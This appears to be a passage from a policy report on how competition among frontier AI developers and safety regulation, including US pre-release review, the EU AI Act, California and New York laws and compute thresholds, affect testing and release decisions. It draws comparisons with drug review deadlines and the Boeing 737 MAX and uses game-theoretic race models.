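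These costs would give any company a reason to go without such protections until something went wrong, and a race would strengthen that reason. OpenAI added several of these protections within weeks, so it could probably have added them earlier. But it may have left them out because it misjudged which work was dangerous, rather than because it was short of time. None of these accounts describes anyone skipping a check to meet a deadline.

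Several rivals had similar accidents within months of each other, which doesn't settle the question either. They were all under competitive pressure, but they were also running similar tests on models whose hacking abilities had improved quickly. Testing less would not have been safer, because a company that never tested its models for hacking would have released them without knowing what they could do.

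### Restraint that may also pay

Companies have sometimes held back models. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to selected organizations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

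Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales, which is evidence that competition doesn't always lead companies to release as soon as they can. The danger seems to have been real. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in its ability to exploit software flaws. It was less clear whether Mythos was much better at finding them in practice.

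A restricted release can also be good for business. It advertises how powerful a model is, makes early access more valuable to the chosen partners, and gives competitors fewer chances to study the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some people are skeptical of the industry's warnings. It also reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about catastrophe. They probably would not have asked for this if they thought the warnings were good marketing. Another investor considered the warnings credible.

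The restriction's commercial benefits make it weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if caution hurt its business, though it was no less useful to the organizations that had time to repair their software. A company that is ahead also loses less by waiting, and Anthropic probably had some lead in hacking ability because its model was seven months ahead of the trend. It would be stronger evidence of caution if a company held back a finished model after a rival had released a better one.

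OpenAI came closer to that in August 2026, when it slowed the release of Astra and paused some training for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on August 14, after OpenAI had begun to slow down, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Karnofsky had written in February that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy of this kind. It is debatable whether two weeks counts as significant, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at this level of danger, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

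### Why the order of events is not enough

Frontier developers release models so often that almost any decision comes soon after a rival's launch, so timing alone is weak evidence that a company weakened a policy in response to a rival. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a company's rivals together launch a major model every three weeks on average, at random times. A policy change on a randomly chosen day would then have a 49% chance of falling within two weeks after a launch, even if the company paid no attention to its rivals.

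Two companies' decisions can also have a common cause. A new training method may let several developers finish models at about the same time, and a change of government may lead them all to expect less regulation. Qi's model predicts that release dates will cluster, but they would also cluster if companies received new chips in the same month or wanted to announce products before the same conference.

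Internal records could help distinguish between these explanations. The most useful would show when testing of each model began and ended, which version was tested, and how many hours people and automated systems spent testing it. If a company's tests were shorter only just after a rival's release, competition would be the likely cause. If they became steadily shorter whatever rivals did, better automation would explain the change more easily. A fair comparison would also separate major new models from small updates, which usually need less testing.

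Internal deadlines would be even better evidence. If managers moved a launch forward by two weeks the day after a rival's announcement, and shortened testing to fit, their messages would show both the cause and its effect on safety. Records of who objected and what managers decided would show whether the company knew it was taking more risk.

Staffing records would show whether a company moved people from safety testing to product work when it fell behind, but even basic facts about staffing can be hard to establish from outside. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Even if both sides agreed on whether the team still exists, one would still need to know how many people assessed these risks before and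 after July.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was listed on a stock market. Companies may also manage risks that they don't mention in their annual reports.

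Anthropic's new policy may produce better evidence, because it requires the company to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Karnofsky says that if Anthropic went ahead with a high-risk model, the report would have to discuss how the company's capabilities and safeguards compared with those of its competitors. That would put a competitive reason on record close to the time of the decision. But Anthropic writes the reports, decides what to leave out of the public version, and must submit them for outside review only in certain circumstances.

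## Can regulation make companies move faster?

Safety rules can slow companies down because following them takes time, but they can also give companies a reason to hurry. A company may want to release a model before a rule takes effect, overtake a rival that the rule holds back, or submit its model for government review before anyone else does. There is good evidence that some rules have delayed releases in Europe, but much less evidence that any rule has sped companies up.

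### Releasing a model before a rule starts

In the summer of 2025, the EU's AI Act gave developers a reason to hurry, because general-purpose models launched before August 2 would get two extra years to comply. A company with a nearly finished model could have shortened its tests to launch a few weeks early and gain this time.

The extra time was probably not worth much to a frontier developer. Demirer and colleagues found that leading models usually hold their position for only a few months, so most models from early 2025 will have lost their customers well before August 2027 to newer models, which have to comply anyway. Enforcement began only in August 2026, so a company that missed the cutoff still had a year before the Commission could take action against it.

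OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the cutoff. If the longer deadline had mattered much to OpenAI, it would probably have tried to launch a week earlier. It is unclear whether any other companies hurried to launch before the cutoff. Researchers could compare launches in the weeks just before it, and how long those models were tested, with launches in the same weeks of other years.

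Legislators give companies an incentive to release models sooner when they allow older models more time to comply. They could avoid this by applying a rule to every model from the same day, but companies would then have to write safety documents for products already in use, including some they were about to retire.

### Compliance costs and company size

Writing a safety framework, hiring lawyers and setting up a system for reporting incidents may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If these tasks cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, they would take up 20% of revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue, 2% for one with $500 million and 0.1% for one with $10 billion. Alphabet's planned capital expenditure for 2026 is about 20,000 times that hypothetical $10 million.

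The real costs of compliance are harder to establish. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system for high-risk AI. The higher figure is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of €500 million, but almost 7% for a startup with revenue of €5 million. The estimate covers AI used for purposes such as hiring. Frontier developers have other duties, such as assessing whether a model could help with cyberattacks, and those probably cost more.

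Some safety costs grow with the company. For example, the computing power OpenAI needs to monitor its own models rises with the amount of research it does. A cost like this gives a large developer much less of an advantage over a small one than a fixed cost does.

A fixed cost doesn't directly encourage a company to hurry, because the company pays the same amount whether it releases a model in March or in June. But high fixed costs can keep small companies out of the market, and the number of competitors affects the race. Economic models give different results on whether having fewer rivals makes the race safer. New York's revenue threshold spares small developers the heaviest duties, but it also gives growing companies a reason to stay below it.

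### Rules that cover only some companies

A rule is more likely to change who wins a race when it covers only some competitors. Armstrong and colleagues' model can illustrate this with two companies and invented numbers. As in the earlier example, the leader's advantage is 0.3, and each company considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. Without a rule, the leader keeps its safety level at 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Now suppose a law requires a safety level of at least 0.5.

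If the law covers both companies, the follower's safety level can't go below 0.5. Since the leader is 0.3 ahead, it can raise its own safety level as high as 0.8, well above the legal minimum, and still win.

If the law covers only the leader, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.2 (0.5 − 0.3), and the leader can't legally respond by lowering its own.

| Who has to obey the law | Who wins | Chance of disaster |
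|---|---|---|
| Neither company | Leader | 70% |
| Both companies | Leader | 20% |
| Only the leader | Follower | 80% |
| Only the follower | Leader | 20% |

A law that covers only the follower works as well as one that covers both companies, because the leader takes risks only to keep the follower from overtaking it. A law that covers only the leader is worse than no law.

This last result depends on how strict the law is. If the minimum safety level is f and the leader's advantage is Δ, a law that covers only the leader lets the follower win with a safety level of just under f − Δ. Without the law, the leader would have won with a safety level of Δ. The law therefore increases the danger when f is between Δ and 2Δ. If the leader's advantage were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the same law would reduce the chance of disaster from 90% to 60%. The leader would still lose the race, so it would have a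 reason to oppose a law that made everyone safer.

The American pre-release review comes closest to a law that covers only the leader, because it leaves out open-weight models, including those of the closest Chinese competitors. It doesn't restrict those models after release either, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But a review of up to 30 days can erase a company's lead only if a rival is less than about 30 days behind.

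People also disagree about whom the exemption helps. Nolan reports that it could benefit companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. It could also hurt open-weight developers if customers come to prefer closed models that the government has approved.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to the Fable and Mythos models of a single company, Anthropic, and the public lost access to them, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again on July 1, after the government lifted its restrictions, as the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports.

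OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 and could have gained while Anthropic's models were unavailable, but the government asked it to limit its release too. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic withdrew its models. That makes it less likely that OpenAI brought the launch forward to take advantage of the withdrawal.

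### The 30-day review

In the June executive order published by the White House, the government's 30 days of access come before a model's release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Press accounts often describe the 30 days as coming before public release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and developers can work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

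An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days. According to Lawfare, the loudest public objection was that it would slow American developers in the race with China. Trump reportedly called off the signing after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply "without delaying new model releases" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

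Sacks is right if a company can prepare its launch while the government tests the model. This may be difficult because the review comes when the model is nearly ready for launch and limits employees' access to it. The company would also have to store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it, Axios reports. A developer that relies on its newest model for research could lose up to a month of that use.

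The order includes none of these details, and the administration had still not published the framework by October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

A company that expects to wait 30 days for government testing might shorten its own tests and submit the model 30 days sooner to keep its launch date. Government testing would then replace some of the company's. Since the government's benchmark measures hacking ability, the model could get less testing for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

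A review could also turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose officials could examine only one model at a time and took the full 30 days for each. A company that submitted its model one day before its rival could then release it 30 days earlier, which would make finishing first much more valuable. If officials examined both models at once, the lead would remain one day.

The order limits how long the government can have access to a model, but it does not set a minimum number of models the government must be able to review at once, so a queue could form. There is no public evidence of one so far. Because the review is voluntary, a company waiting in a queue could decide to go ahead without it, although the export controls on Anthropic may make companies reluctant to do so.

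GPT-5.6 gives some idea of how long a review can delay a release, although it came out before the framework was ready. OpenAI had planned an open launch for June 26. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that, at the government's request, the company started with a preview for about 20 government-approved organizations. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the general release followed on July 9, so the restriction lasted 13 days. Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline for the first five of those days, which limited what OpenAI lost to its rival.

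OpenAI accepted the delay as the best path to a broader release but objected to making the process permanent, because it "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend against cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened other developers, and that the government now has a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. If so, the order's disclaimer about mandatory licenses is little guide to what happens when companies refuse.

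### Developers that can't see the rules

According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, the review's details are known only to the companies taking part, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. A company that knows the criteria can design its tests and security to meet them in advance, while others may have to redo this work when they reach the frontier.

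Twenty-eight organizations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), they argued that secrecy puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage and may entrench the largest developers. Stan (2026) made the same case in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The International Center for Law & Economics had warned in June that the process could favor established companies and slow innovation (ICLE 2026, *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*).

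These are predictions, and nobody has yet pointed to a smaller developer that lost a customer or delayed a model because of the review. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, according to Axios. They would avoid the delay but also miss any advantage that government approval brings with customers.

### Deadlines for drug reviews

Drug regulation is a test of what happens when reviewers have deadlines. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for reviewing their applications. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn studied whether these deadlines affected the timing of approvals, and whether drugs approved just before a deadline later caused more problems.

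Approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. In the figures they first published, the drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later needing the FDA's strongest warning label.

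These figures are very imprecise because few drugs have such serious problems. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed some of the data. The drugs themselves may explain part of the difference, since reviewers can approve easy cases early but are more likely to need until the deadline for difficult ones. The study suggests that deadlines can make reviews less safe, but it doesn't prove that rushing caused the problems.

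The deadlines in this case put pressure on the regulator, not on the companies. The 30-day limit could put similar pressure on the officials who test AI models, especially if several models arrive together. Cutting the period from 90 days to 30 made the review less likely to delay a release, but it also gave officials a third of the time to find a problem. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, but the American order doesn't give officials the power to block a model, so the company can go ahead if they run out of time.

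### Models that reached Europe late

Regulation seems to have delayed some model releases in Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

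Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the dataset's 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets mainly to regulation, and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

The only delay that kept Europeans from the highest-performing model of the time was a 71-day wait for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Even then, European software developers could use the model through its programming interface as soon as Americans could.

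The main obstacle was data protection law, particularly the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or video faced more difficulty than text-only models. In July 2024, for example, Meta said it would withhold a multimodal Llama model from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", Space War reported. The UK has similar laws but had fewer delays. GovAI thinks this is probably because the EU enforced its rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify how they apply to language models.

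The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the period studied, and enforcement had not yet begun.

Delays have become less common. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK, though they gave some specialized or powerful models only to selected organizations. GovAI suggests that companies may have become better at complying, or that regulators may have made the rules clearer. If clearer rules were the reason, much of the earlier delay came from uncertainty about the law rather than from its requirements.

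The count of delays attributed to regulation may be too high, because it had to be based on companies' public explanations. A company that isn't ready to launch in Europe may prefer to blame the law.

The study also can't show whether regulation slows development. Each late model was already available in the United States, so the company had finished building it, and a delay in Europe did not necessarily hold up work on the next one. Because GovAI measured delays relative to the United States, a rule that delayed or sped up a launch everywhere would not appear in the results. A later release is also not necessarily safer, and most of these delays concerned privacy rather than catastrophic risk.

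### The argument that safety rules lose the race

John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, wants governments to consider such delays when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). Others go much further and argue that a country with strict safety rules will lose the AI race to one without them.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The following month, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. According to the AI Now Institute, the technology industry has used the idea of an arms race with China to oppose regulation since the mid-2010s, including a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms.

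Similar worries helped postpone the EU's high-risk rules. European industry groups said compliance would discourage investment, and American companies called the rules too restrictive and unclear, as Wharton reports. Germany pushed for exemptions for industrial AI because companies such as Siemens already had to follow product safety rules. The postponement gave companies 16 more months to prepare for the rules on uses such as hiring, but companies that had prepared on time had paid for it earlier than necessary. A company that expects another postponement has less reason to start early.

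Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that it rests on three false assumptions:

- A country that moves faster will gain a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow innovation substantially.
- Moving faster without safeguards makes a country more secure overall.

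Abiri disputes the idea of a lasting lead, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Deregulation might therefore give only a few months' advantage, while the loss of oversight could last much longer.

Abiri also argues that clear rules can help companies innovate, because uncertainty about liability makes them hesitate. GovAI's finding that delays fell, possibly as regulators clarified the law, fits this view. But much of the research Abiri cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. A 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. A car company can usually recover from losing a few months to a new emissions standard, but an AI company might not recover from a similar delay if the winner takes most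 of the market.

On security, Abiri argues that deregulation spreads dangers that no country can contain, from disinformation to help with biological weapons. If each government drops its safeguards because it fears the others will, they all end up less safe. Askell and colleagues described the same collective action problem among companies.

The shrinking gap between American and Chinese systems also supports the other side. When two countries are nearly level, a rule that delays one of them by two months could change which is ahead, as in the example of a law that covers only the leader. Abiri answers that such a short lead isn't worth the danger. That is convincing as long as the loser can catch up, but recursive self-improvement might let the winner stay ahead permanently. Abiri expects such a race to end with countries deploying systems they can't control, in which case finishing first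 would not make the winner secure.

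## Can following the rules leave a company taking more risk?

A company can obey every rule and still release a dangerous product. It may put its effort into what it has to document, even if the main danger lies elsewhere. It may design the product so that a rule doesn't cover it. It may also treat the legal minimum as proof that the product is safe, or as protection against lawsuits.

A rule that fails in one of these ways often leaves the risk unchanged. It increases the risk only if it takes time away from more useful safety work, pushes the company toward a more dangerous design, or makes people less careful because they think the law has dealt with the problem.

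### Paperwork and testing

Suppose a safety team has 1,000 hours to test a model before its release, and a new law requires reports that take 300 hours to write. If the company hires nobody, the team has 700 hours left for testing. The model may then be less safe, unless writing the reports helps the team notice problems it would otherwise have missed.

SB 53 sets no particular standards for companies' disclosures, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. A developer has to explain whether and how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, so it could comply by accurately describing weak tests. New York can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less.

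Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies learn to satisfy a rule's categories without reducing the harm those categories are meant to capture, and that audits and certificates then create "a false sense of control". Paz offers no data, and AI companies do not publish the staffing records that would show whether they have moved people from testing to paperwork.

The case for disclosure is that outsiders can check what companies report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, in which companies choose their own methods and disclose the results, and government bodies verify them. But California still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. In November 2026 the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety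 framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### Products that fall outside a rule

Legal scholars call conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose "avoision", a category between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) examined how companies might do this under the EU's AI Act. They sorted the possibilities into three tiers by what a company is trying to achieve, and matched each tier with a case from another field.

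| Tier | What an AI company might do | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Escape the law completely | Add a person who approves the AI's output, so that the product seems less autonomous | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, which EU rules on genetic modification did not cover |
| Qualify for an exemption | Release a model as open source or for research while keeping key details private | Japan used a research exemption from whaling limits to kill about 330 whales a year |
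| Move to a category with lighter duties | Present the product, or the company's own role, as a less regulated type | Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck, which faced easier environmental rules |

The human reviewer in the first row may catch few mistakes, because people tend to rely too much on advice from AI. The product would then be about as risky as it was without the law. The rule on seeds could have increased risk. Radiation changes genes at random, so producers who chose it to escape the rule may have switched to a less predictable method.

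Yew and colleagues acknowledge that avoision under the AI Act has been little documented so far, and they offer their examples as hypotheses. The incentive they describe is avoiding compliance costs of up to €400,000, which is a tiny sum for a frontier developer. Such a company also can't gain much from the open-source exemption, because the Act denies it to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The most important boundary for frontier developers is therefore the one between general-purpose models that are classed as posing systemic risk and those that are not.

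### Computing thresholds

Legislators usually set this threshold by the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model. Each addition or multiplication of two numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. In the EU, the duties for models with systemic risk begin at 10^25 operations, while California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26, ten times as many.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond FLOPs* that regulators treat the total number of operations used in training as a rough measure of how advanced a model is. This total doesn't reflect the quality of the data or the efficiency of the training method. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can produce strong abilities with far fewer operations. A threshold therefore always misses some dangerous models and catches some harmless ones. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn still want clear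 criteria, because a vague test would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them.

A training-compute threshold can miss important models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.

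California's law covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above it. If so, Anthropic still has to publish a safety framework. But the law requires transparency reports only for new or substantially modified frontier models, as the National Law Review explains, so Anthropic could lawfully release most of its 2026 models without one. The law's provision for telling the state about risks from a company's internal use of its models also concerns frontier models, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

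Efficient training saves money and time regardless of the law, so the figures are not evidence that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid it. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said a lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

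A fixed threshold also covers less over time. If developers needed only a third as many operations each year to reach the same ability, a model that took 9 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 two years later. The law would cover only the first model, although the two would be equally dangerous.

McCandlish also blamed the computing-power threshold for leaving the Hugging Face breach outside the law, but that is less certain. Pho reports that California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, but the state could have meant the harm done, not the computing power used. McCandlish was also talking about a rival's model, and acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't have other developers' training data.

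Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that some developers might stop training just below a rule's threshold, which could leave their models more prone to errors and bias. But less training would probably also make the models less able to help with a cyberattack or a weapon, so the risk of catastrophe might fall.

Legislators have tried to make it harder for developers to avoid the rules by staying under a compute threshold. The European Commission can add models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if they pose systemic risks, and developers can argue that a model above that threshold poses none. The version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from larger ones. California's Department of Technology has to recommend by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, whether to change the state's definitions, according to California Agency Reports' *Report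 Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### The legal minimum as a defense

In American negligence law, obeying a safety rule is usually evidence that a company was careful, but the company can still be liable. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that federal law blocks many state lawsuits over medical devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it refused to give a drug company similar protection for a warning label the FDA had approved.

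Suppose an extra test costs $2 million and reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. If the company would have to pay for the accident, the test saves it $10 million on average and is worth doing. If obeying the law protects the company from all lawsuits, the test saves it nothing in damages, and the company has little reason to do more than the law requires.

Protecting companies from lawsuits when they follow the rules is easier to defend if a regulator has set a demanding standard and checked that the product meets it. Under the laws in California and New York, companies write their own safety frameworks. If following its own framework also protected a company from lawsuits, the company would be deciding how careful it had to be.

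### The Boeing 737 MAX

Competition and the wish to avoid a regulatory requirement together shaped the development of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, wrong readings from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described the history in its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of the 737's main competitor. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft, but in 2011, when American Airlines was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus, it decided to put new engines on the 737.

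Airlines would save money if their 737 pilots could fly the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. Boeing made this a goal of the program and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required simulator training. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They decided to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

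In 2016 Boeing changed its MCAS software so that it could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6 degrees in the original design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, found in 2019 that Boeing had not properly updated its certification documents and that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS. Boeing also assumed that pilots would react quickly if the software activated by mistake. According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

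Boeing wanted to avoid the training requirement, which gave it a reason to say little about MCAS, and pilots first learned of the software after the crash in Indonesia. Competition made the requirement more expensive for Boeing, because an airline that disliked the cost of training could buy from Airbus. The requirement did not make MCAS itself dangerous, since Boeing could have connected the software to two sensors regardless of the rule.

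Boeing and the FAA maintained that the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations. The House committee answered that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was flawed.

The closest parallel in AI is deciding whether a change makes a model new. Under SB 53, a developer saves work if it can describe an update as too small to need a transparency report. But Boeing went further than avoision. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The case therefore shows both how a rule can distort a design and what can happen when a company misleads its regulator.

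Regulation of the two industries also differs. An airliner needs government approval before it can carry passengers, while no American law requires a license for a frontier model. Aviation authorities have decades of accident records, which AI regulators lack. Aviation authorities also grounded every 737 MAX within days of the second crash, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it.

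### Rules that strengthen safety teams

A legal duty can also help the people inside a company who want it to be more careful. A manager can easily postpone a test that only the safety team wants. If skipping the test would break the law, the team has a better argument for staff and computing power, and for delaying the release.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, covering fairness, privacy, safety and related subjects. The studies show that responsible AI work has become more professional and routine since 2019, but that employees often still lack training and support from their organizations. Deng and colleagues recommend that governments use the prospect of regulation to encourage companies to build their capacity for this work. They also want rules to focus more on real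 accountability than on following procedures, which suggests that they see a risk of empty paperwork too.

The review is better evidence about working conditions than about safety. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. Interviews can show whether employees feel they have more authority, but not whether the company's products have become less dangerous. Most of the research covered is not about frontier developers. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft.

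A larger budget helps only if the team can spend it on the right dangers. In the earlier example, a company that hires five testers because of a new law may be safer even if two of them spend all their time on reports. If the company instead replaces testers with lawyers because of the law, it has a larger compliance budget but does less testing.

### The Porter hypothesis

Rules may also lead companies to find better methods. Porter and van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995) that pollution is often a sign of waste, so a strict but flexible rule can push a company to discover improvements that partly or fully cover the cost of complying. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. The weak version is only that rules encourage innovation, while the strong version is that companies often end up more competitive.

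Critics ask why a company would need a law to make it do something profitable. One answer is that managers overlook opportunities. Another is that no company wants to pay for an uncertain improvement that its rivals may copy or ignore, but a common rule makes all of them invest.

The evidence is better for the weak version than for the strong one. In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), Jaffe and Palmer found that American manufacturing industries spent more on research after their compliance costs rose, but found little sign of additional patents. The 2017 review that Abiri cites found mostly small effects on competitiveness, which also supports only the weak version.

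The strong version may not apply well to AI safety. A factory that stops wasting chemicals lowers its bills, but a developer that tests whether its model could help someone make biological weapons gains little that customers would pay for. Monitoring is a more promising case, because a company that can supervise its agents cheaply can also sell them for more demanding work.

Companies also tend to innovate in whatever a rule measures. A rule that requires proof of safety encourages them to develop better tests, while a limit on computing power, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out, encourages them to train models more efficiently. More efficient training makes powerful models cheaper for everyone, including careless developers.

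### When rules help in a race

The value of a safety rule also depends on how companies would behave without it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which two companies need W rounds to reach a large prize, B. Each round also brings a smaller benefit, b, which goes to the faster company or is shared if they are equally fast. A safe company pays a cost, c, in every round. An unsafe company avoids this cost and moves s times as fast, but it may suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback is p for a company that is unsafe throughout.

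Companies can always act safely, always act unsafely, or start safely and then copy their rival's last move. They tend to imitate whichever strategy earns more.

Consider a short race, in which the prize is worth far more than the benefits along the way. Two safe companies share the prize after W rounds. Two unsafe companies share it s times as fast, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p. Both are better off being safe if

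1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s.

A company deciding alone also has to consider what its rival might do. Against a safe rival, a safe company gets half of the prize and an unsafe one gets all of it. Against an unsafe rival, a safe company gets nothing and an unsafe one gets half. If both kinds of rival are equally likely, safety pays only if

½ > s(1 − p)(1 + ½), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Cimpeanu and colleagues used the same two limits. Han and colleagues recommend regulation between them, where companies' individual and collective interests conflict. Companies choose safety without a rule above the upper limit, while a rule below the lower limit makes them give up a benefit that, for them, outweighs the risk. The table shows the results of the two formulas at different speeds.

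| Speed of an unsafe company (safe = 1) | Chance of a setback at which a rule does harm | Chance at which a rule helps | Chance at which a rule is unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Below 9% | 9% to 70% | Above 70% |
| 1.5 | Below 33% | 33% to 78% | Above 78% |
| 2 | Below 50% | 50% to 83% | Above 83% |
| 3 | Below 67% | 67% to 89% | Above 89% |

A rule helps under the widest range of conditions when cutting corners saves little time. Unsafe companies then gain almost nothing as a group, but a small speed advantage is still enough for one company to win the whole prize.

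"Harm" in the table means that companies earn less, not that accidents become more likely. Han and colleagues also tested setbacks that hurt the other companies in the race and found similar results, but they measured welfare by what the competitors earn. If the public also loses an amount equal to the company's share of the prize in a setback, repeating the calculation with a speed of 1.5 lowers the point at which a rule starts to help from 33% to 17%. If the public loses ten times as much, that point falls to 3%.

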